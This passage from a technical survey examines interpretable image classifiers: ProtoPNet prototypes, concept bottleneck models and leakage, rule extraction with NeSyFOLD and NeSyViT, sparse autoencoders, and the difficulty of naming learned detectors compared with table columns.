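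The corrective layer learned only from JPEG settings, yet it also reduced the distraction from camera type. This suggests that networks use a broad family of fine traces. In UrbanCars, by contrast, suppressing one visible shortcut strengthened another. Extra blurring and colour changes raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent, but part of that gain may come from training on greyscale pictures, since many sketches have no colour.

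None of the newer methods seems well suited to finding this cue. A compression trace covers the whole picture, so there is no single region to highlight or hide. An image generator is also unlikely to produce the trace from a description. TCAV could test for it with two sets of differently compressed pictures, but only if someone had first thought of compression.

Stojnić and colleagues measured the natural link between camera data and labels without explaining any model's decisions. Many cameras store the maker, aperture and exposure time under named headings in the image file, so a program can compare the values under each heading with the labels. This can reveal a possible shortcut that no viewer would notice, but it doesn't show whether a model uses it. It also works only if the files still contain these records. In Re-LAION-2B, a collection of roughly two billion captioned pictures from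 the web, only about 40 million did.

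## Image models built to give readable rules: prototypes, concepts and extracted logic

Researchers use attribution maps and concept scores to examine a classifier after training. They can also design a classifier so that people can read its rule, as the doctors read the asthma rule. The terms of that rule came from column headings. Designers of image models have to find terms elsewhere, and they have tried patches of training images, human-labelled concepts, and filters that a program names after training.

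### Comparing parts of birds

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. They trained it on photographs of 200 bird species, cropped to the bird.

A convolutional network first turns the picture into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of at least 128 numbers at each position. A *prototype* is a list of the same length, and each species has ten of them, which makes 2,000 in all. To compare a prototype with a grid position, the network subtracts one list from the other, squares the differences and adds them up. It converts this squared distance, d², into a similarity:

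s = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose each list has only two numbers, the prototype is (0.5, 0.2) and ε is 0.0001. At a position with the numbers (0.6, 0.3), d² is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 and the similarity is ln(1.02/0.0201), or 3.93. At a position with (0.1, 0.7), d² is 0.41 and the similarity is 1.23. The network keeps only the highest similarity on the grid. In one of the paper's examples, a picture of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

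The last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species. A prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for all others. Later training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so a species' score depends mainly on what the bird resembles. An image of a red-bellied woodpecker had similarity scores of 6.499 for a head prototype and 4.392 for a wing prototype. With weights of 1, these would add 10.891 to the species' score.

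During training, two extra terms in the loss pull each picture towards at least one prototype of its own species and away from those of other species. Chen and colleagues then replace each prototype with the nearest grid position from a training picture of the same species, so it corresponds to a patch of a real photograph that a user can look at.

*This looks like what?* (2025) gives three reasons why people consider prototype models interpretable: the last layer is a simple weighted sum, the answer depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but the third depends on what the network has learned to treat as similar.

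### Why two patches match

A patch that shows a bird's foot could stand for the foot's colour, outline or texture. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, tested which of these mattered. They trained a ProtoPNet on the same birds, altered the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of each picture, and recorded how far its similarity to each prototype fell. They changed the shape by shifting pixels in waves and reduced the texture by smoothing away fine detail.

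To describe a prototype across all the training pictures, they averaged these falls in similarity, weighting each picture by its original similarity to the prototype. If a change of hue lowers the similarity to a foot prototype from 4 to 3 in one picture, but leaves it at 0.5 in another where the feet are hidden, the plain average fall is 0.5. The weighted average is (4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0)/4.5 = 0.89, which is closer to the fall of 1 in the picture where the feet are visible.

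One prototype showed webbed feet, but the network matched it mainly by hue and very little by shape. The pictures of other species that matched it best showed red feet, though a viewer would probably expect it to match other web-footed birds. Another prototype seemed to show a red eye, but its best matches had dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked much alike, yet the network matched one mostly by shape and contrast, two by hue and one by texture.

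These scores are better for comparing prototypes than for comparing cues, because Nauta and colleagues adjusted the strength of each alteration until it moved the network's activations by the same average amount. If the network hardly responded to saturation, they would have had to change saturation more to reach that amount. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of texture and shape by estimating the damage without using the network under test. It is also unclear how well the scores carry over to new pictures. Nauta and colleagues report that scores from training and test pictures agree, but their very small p-values would normally mean that the scores differed.

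### Matches that mislead

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that the similarity ProtoPNet computes can differ from the similarity a person sees. In one experiment, the researchers added noise too faint for people to notice to a picture of a bird. A prototype of a bird's head, which had matched the head in the original picture, now matched the bird's stomach even more strongly. The network still classified the species correctly. The researchers designed the noise to cause this mismatch, so the experiment shows that such mismatches are possible, not that they happen in ordinary photographs.

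Their second experiment is closer to ordinary use. They applied strong JPEG compression to the pictures of 100 of the 200 species and trained the network on the whole collection. On compressed test pictures of those species, the prototypes matched sensible parts of the bird with high similarity, but the similarities dropped sharply and accuracy fell when the same pictures were left uncompressed. The network had therefore learned to rely on traces of compression, but a user would have seen only a bird's head matched to a similar head.

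Training on noisy or altered pictures made the matches more robust but somewhat reduced accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues ask for caution but don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

Prototypes can also come from the background. Chen and colleagues found that the training patches nearest to such prototypes usually belong to several species, so a program can find and remove these prototypes. But if only one species in the collection stood on snow, the patches nearest to a snow prototype would all come from that species, and the program would keep the prototype. A user could still see the snow in the displayed patch, which an ordinary network doesn't provide.

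A prototype may not correspond to a single concept. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes prototypes that combine throats and heads of different colours. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) points out that training uses no concept labels, so prototypes may capture recurring visual patterns that have no name.

*Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) describes a model in which one prototype can cover several separate patches, which suits features such as horns and facial markings. The prototypes come from example pictures with the animal isolated from its surroundings, so they should not show scenery. But if the network receives the whole photograph when it classifies a new animal, its activations at the horns can still include information from the surroundings, because a transformer combines patches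 from all over the picture.

### Named concepts and leakage

*Concept bottleneck models*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use named concepts instead of image patches. One part of the model predicts a list of concepts from the picture, such as "webbed feet" or "yellow wing". A second part predicts the bird's species from those concept scores alone. People have labelled the concepts in the training pictures, so the model can be trained to predict both the concepts and the species correctly.

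In effect, the first part fills in a table of concept scores and the second part uses the table to calculate the answer. If the second part is a weighted sum, each concept adds or subtracts points, as in the pneumonia risk score. A user who notices that the model has wrongly detected webbed feet can set the score for that concept to zero and recalculate the answer.

However, a score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and every bird has either both webbed feet and a flat bill or neither. The bill score is 0.8 when the concept is present and 0.1 when it is absent. The feet score equals the bill score on land but is 0.1 higher on water. With a cut-off of 0.5, both scores are right for every picture. Yet the feet score minus the bill score is 0.1 on water and 0 on land. If the second part gives the feet a weight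 of +40 and the bill a weight of −40, water adds 4 points to the score for "waterbird", although neither concept is about water.

Researchers call this *leakage*. Someone reading the weights might conclude that a flat bill is evidence against a waterbird, much as a doctor could misread the asthma and inhaler columns when their effects were split between them. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in this example, but also legitimate information about how clearly each concept is visible.

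Concept detectors can also learn shortcuts, so labelling concepts can move a shortcut from the species to one of the concepts. If most photographs of web-footed birds show water, a detector can learn to predict "webbed feet" from the water, just as a network trained on Waterbirds learns to predict "waterbird" from it. Rounding doesn't fix this, and a test on similar pictures would not reveal it. But because the concept has a name, a researcher knows what to test and can, for example, paste web-footed birds onto land.

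One useful check is whether a concept matches the right part of the picture. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) tests this on images of birds, other animals and cars in which people had marked parts, such as the wing, with a point. The patch at each point passes if the name of any of its ten most similar concept prototypes mentions the part. A high proportion of the patches passed.

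The test is lenient because it allows ten attempts and checks only the part, so "solid yellow wing" would count as a success on a blue wing. It also misses some good matches, such as "solid orange feather", which can describe a patch correctly without naming the part. The result shows that the model often connects wings with wing concepts. Finding out whether the score for "yellow wing" depends on the wing's colour or on the scenery would require changing each separately.

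### Logic rules from filters

In *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) write rules about the filters of an ordinary convolutional network. They trained a VGG16 to recognise scenes such as bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, then measured how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer responded to each training picture. They recorded a 1 if the response was above the filter's threshold and a 0 otherwise. The threshold is 0.6 times the filter's average response plus 0.7 times its standard deviation, so a filter with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 counts as active above 9.5.

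This produces a table with a row for every picture and a column for every filter. A program called FOLD-SE-M learns rules from the table. Padalkar and colleagues give this example of a finished rule:

`target(X, 'bathroom') :- not bed(X), bathtub(X), not ab1(X)`

This rule classifies picture X as a bathroom if the "bed" filter is inactive, the "bathtub" filter is active, and an exception called ab1, which has its own rule, does not apply. Before the naming step, the two filters had only numbers, 3 and 54.

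To name a filter, a program finds the ten pictures that activate it most and keeps the regions where the filter responded. It compares these regions with masks in which people have labelled each pixel with the object it belongs to. For each object, the program calculates the share of each region that the object covers, adds up the shares over the ten pictures and rescales the totals to give a score. The filter's name includes every object whose score is within a set margin of the highest. For example, if the scores are 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for door and 0.1 for drawer, a margin of 0.1 gives the name "cabinets1 door1". The digits distinguish filters that share a name.

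A filter's name can be wrong even if the masks are perfect. A filter that responds to white, shiny surfaces would get the name "bathtub" if the ten pictures that activate it most strongly showed bathtubs, because the masks label objects and not shininess.

Padalkar and colleagues checked the names by looking at the regions that activated each filter in test pictures. They counted a name as correct if at least one of its objects was clearly visible there. Wider margins gave higher scores, partly because they produced longer names, which list more objects that could match.

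### Shorter rules with misleading names

Vision transformers don't have convolutional filters of this kind in their last layers, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes them as harder to extract rules from. In *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) designed a successor for them, NeSyViT, which replaces the transformer's last layer with 128 units. Training pushes each unit's output towards 0 or 1, keeps most units at 0, and gives pictures of the same class similar patterns of output. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules from these outputs.

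The table shows accuracy in per cent and the total number of terms in the rules. The NeSyFOLD figures are for a version with extra training that makes each class depend on fewer filters.

| Task | Ordinary VGG16 | NeSyFOLD | Terms | Ordinary transformer | NeSyViT | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97 | 92 | 12 | 99 | 100 | 2 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94 | 86 | 16 | 98 | 99 | 3 |
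| 5 kinds of room | 85 | 67 | 30 | 90 | 98 | 5 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70 | 44 | 65 | 76 | 94 | 14 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98 | 85 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 |

NeSyFOLD's rules were less accurate than the original network, which Padalkar and colleagues attribute to the information lost when filter responses are converted to 0 or 1. With ten kinds of room, the rules gave the same answer as the original network for only 49 per cent of pictures, so they explain that network poorly, although they do describe how the new combination of filters and rules reaches its answers. The drop in accuracy also suggests that the exact strength of a filter's response can carry a lot of information, which makes leakage possible in a concept bottleneck.

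NeSyViT's rules were more accurate than the ordinary transformer on every set of rooms. This advantage may come from how Padalkar and Gupta trained the units rather than from the rules, because they trained the ordinary transformer with a standard loss. A fairer comparison would train both the same way and give one an ordinary last layer.

The rules are short partly because training encourages each unit to respond mainly to one class. The rules for ten kinds of room use about 12 units. One rule is "kitchen if unit 41 is active", which may amount to little more than "kitchen if the network has detected a kitchen".

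The units' names can make such rules harder to understand. The program named unit 41 "floor", so the rule becomes "kitchen if there is a floor". Another rule in the same list classifies a picture with a "bed" but no "bathtub" as a waiting room.

Another list, for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, begins with the rule that a picture without a "shower screen" is a bedroom. The first rule that applies decides the answer. "Not a bedroom" would be a better name for the "shower screen" unit, because the rules for these three rooms averaged 99 per cent accuracy, so the unit must also be active for most kitchens. Otherwise, the first rule would label them bedrooms.

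Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that some names are misleading. When they examined a different set of rules for the same rooms, one unit consistently responded to beds, but two others responded to mixtures of features. They suggest that people also look at maps of where each unit responds. This is practical when there are only a few units, though a map again shows only where a unit responds, not which property it responds to.

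Rules of this kind can also guide corrections. In *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2024) let a user list wanted and unwanted concepts for a class, then retrain the network to move its filters towards or away from them. Because retraining changes the filters, the rules have to come from a new round of extraction and naming, whereas an editor of the pneumonia model could just delete the asthma graph.

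### The same approach on a table

A neural network trained on a table also has internal units without names. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) makes such a network readable with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a new, usually longer list of features, only some of which are active for any given input. It learns to write the list so that a linear step can rebuild the original activations from it. A unit in the original layer might respond to both short working hours and large capital gains. Ideally, the new list has a separate feature for each.

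The rebuilding step and the network's last layer are both linear, so Elhadri and colleagues combine them, which makes the model's final score a weighted sum of the features. Suppose a feature adds 0.5 to one unit and 2 to another, and the last layer multiplies those units by 3 and −1. The feature's weight in that sum is then 0.5 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = −0.5.

To interpret a feature, the researchers select the training rows that activate it most and use a rule learner to describe them. On census income data, the rule for one feature was "age <= 20.5 and hours_per_week <= 24.5", and the rule for another was "capital_gain > 34569.0". Across seven datasets, the rules averaged about 2.4 conditions. The model's F1 score was within 0.01 of an ordinary neural network's on all seven.

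Each condition refers to a column, so a computer can check it for every row without using the network and measure how incomplete the rule is. The rule about age and working hours covers 754 of the 1,758 rows (43 per cent) that strongly activate its feature, and some features have no rule.

A model whose rules are short and built from named columns can also be hard to read if each prediction uses many features. On average, about 3 features are active for each prediction about spam, 19 for credit and 115 for types of forest. At 2.2 conditions per rule, explaining one forest prediction could require about 250 conditions.

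### Sparse autoencoders on pictures

Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders on vision models. Padalkar and Gupta describe two projects from 2025. One trained autoencoders on CLIP and improved CLIP's performance and robustness by adjusting a small number of features. The other, PatchSAE, found that when a model is adapted to a new task, most of the improvement comes from features it already had. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers* (Sula, 2026) used sparse autoencoder features to improve attribution maps. The gains ranged from about 10 to 43 per cent on two measures of how well the maps reflect the model's behaviour, and from about 2 to 11 per cent on a third.

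These projects show that the features are useful, even if no one knows what they mean. To use a feature in a readable rule, someone has to name it, usually by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

If the ten pictures that activate a feature most strongly all show red, webbed feet above water, the feature could be responding to the redness, the webbing, the water or some combination. If these properties were columns in a table, a rule learner could compare them across all the rows. With pictures, someone first has to think of the possibilities and then find or make pictures that separate them, as Nauta and colleagues did for hue and shape.

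### Why image rules are harder to read

The difficulties with prototypes, concepts and extracted rules suggest a general argument:

1. A readable rule needs terms whose meaning people know.
2. In a table, the column headings supply these meanings.
3. A pixel has no fixed meaning of its own.
4. The terms of an image rule must therefore be learned detectors.
5. A detector may depend on context, so its name or example patch may not show what it responds to.

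If all of this is right, someone can read every word of an image rule and still misunderstand what the model does.

The "shower screen" rule supports the claim that people need to know what a rule's terms mean. Every word in it is familiar, but the rule is misleading because one name is wrong. A term can also be an image. A patch of a bird's wing can show a pattern that would be hard to describe, provided the viewer can tell which aspect of the patch matters.

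Column headings are less reliable than this argument requires. In the pneumonia data, a heart rate of 0 usually meant that nobody had recorded one. The asthma column was accurate, but part of its effect probably came from faster treatment. Terms in a table can therefore depend on context too. But a reader can learn from a heading what someone meant to record, and can ask the hospital how staff filled in the column. Neither is possible for unit 41 of a transformer, because nobody decided what it should record.

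The claim about pixels holds for ordinary photographs, but it is weaker when the images are aligned, as with cropped faces, or when a cue appears in the same corner each time, like the source tag on the horse photographs. Even then, knowing the position doesn't show which property the model uses.

The terms do not have to be learned detectors. A person can look at each picture and fill in the columns, as someone did when entering "pleural effusion" for the pneumonia patients. A program can also calculate exactly defined properties, such as average brightness or the share of green pixels. But with the first method a person has to label every new picture, and simple measurements are unlikely to distinguish 200 species of birds. The argument for learned detectors is therefore more convincing when limited to models that must be both automatic and accurate.

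Some detectors depend on context or on traces of how a picture was saved, as the compressed bird photographs showed, but others may not. One of NeSyViT's units consistently responded to beds. A researcher could test it further by removing the bed from a picture of a bedroom and adding a bed to a picture of another kind of room. If the unit stopped responding in the first case and started responding in the second, "bed" would be a reasonable name for it.

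A short rule makes such tests easier to plan. The rules for ten kinds of room contain about 12 units, so someone could test each unit in a range of settings. An ordinary network gives no comparable list of units to test. The tests would still cover only the settings someone thought to try.

### The case for a different standard

Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints suited to its subject, so they would not judge image models by the standards used for tables. A rule for a table can be easy to understand if it uses only a few columns, but people would learn little about a photograph from a rule that uses only a few pixels. For natural images, Rudin and colleagues recommend networks that compare cases or separate concepts internally, and that show people parts of the calculation visually.

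They also argue that interpretable models need not lose accuracy, and they cite ProtoPNet and concept bottleneck models as examples from computer vision. Rudin and Chen helped to write both the survey and the ProtoPNet paper. The ProtoPNet paper gives these accuracies, in per cent, on cropped pictures of birds:

| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
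| VGG19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

ProtoPNet was better than the ordinary network with two of the underlying networks and worse with four, by up to 3.5 points. The best ordinary network was 2.1 points ahead of the best ProtoPNet. Differences this small may depend on details of the training. For example, Nauta and colleagues got only 78.3 per cent with DenseNet-121 and could not explain why this was lower than the original 80.2.

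Chen and colleagues raised the accuracy to 84.8 per cent by adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets, close to the 85.1 per cent of a well-known model without such explanations. But combining networks often makes ordinary ones more accurate too, and with ten prototypes per species in each ProtoPNet, the user would have up to 6,000 prototypes to inspect. These results support the idea that readable image models can be nearly as accurate as others, but do not show that they always match them.

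Rudin and colleagues' stronger argument is that people can more easily find faults in a model they understand, and that correcting those faults makes it more accurate in use. Comparing models on a fixed set of bird pictures doesn't measure this benefit. A ProtoPNet that is three points less accurate on the test set might do better outdoors if its developers notice a snow prototype and remove it. Inspecting prototypes would not help with the compressed photographs, because the prototypes don't show the compression.

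Rudin and colleagues also distinguish models that people can understand fully from those they can understand only partly, and they prefer fully understandable models for most tabular data. ProtoPNet is only partly understandable. A person can follow how it uses similarity scores to identify a species, but not how it calculates those scores from the pixels.

Tables can also be hard to read, because they may have thousands of columns and a model can shift an effect from one column to another correlated with it. Pictures are sometimes easier to test, because people can judge an edited picture at a glance. If someone replaces the grass behind a cow with sand, almost anyone can see whether the cow is intact and the scene plausible. It may take a doctor to judge whether a pneumonia patient's record is still realistic after someone changes the age from 40 to 80 and leaves the other 45 columns alone.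 Pictures lose this advantage when the change is invisible. Hoffmann and colleagues' compressed and uncompressed pictures of birds look alike to a viewer, whereas a table with a column for compression would show the difference immediately.
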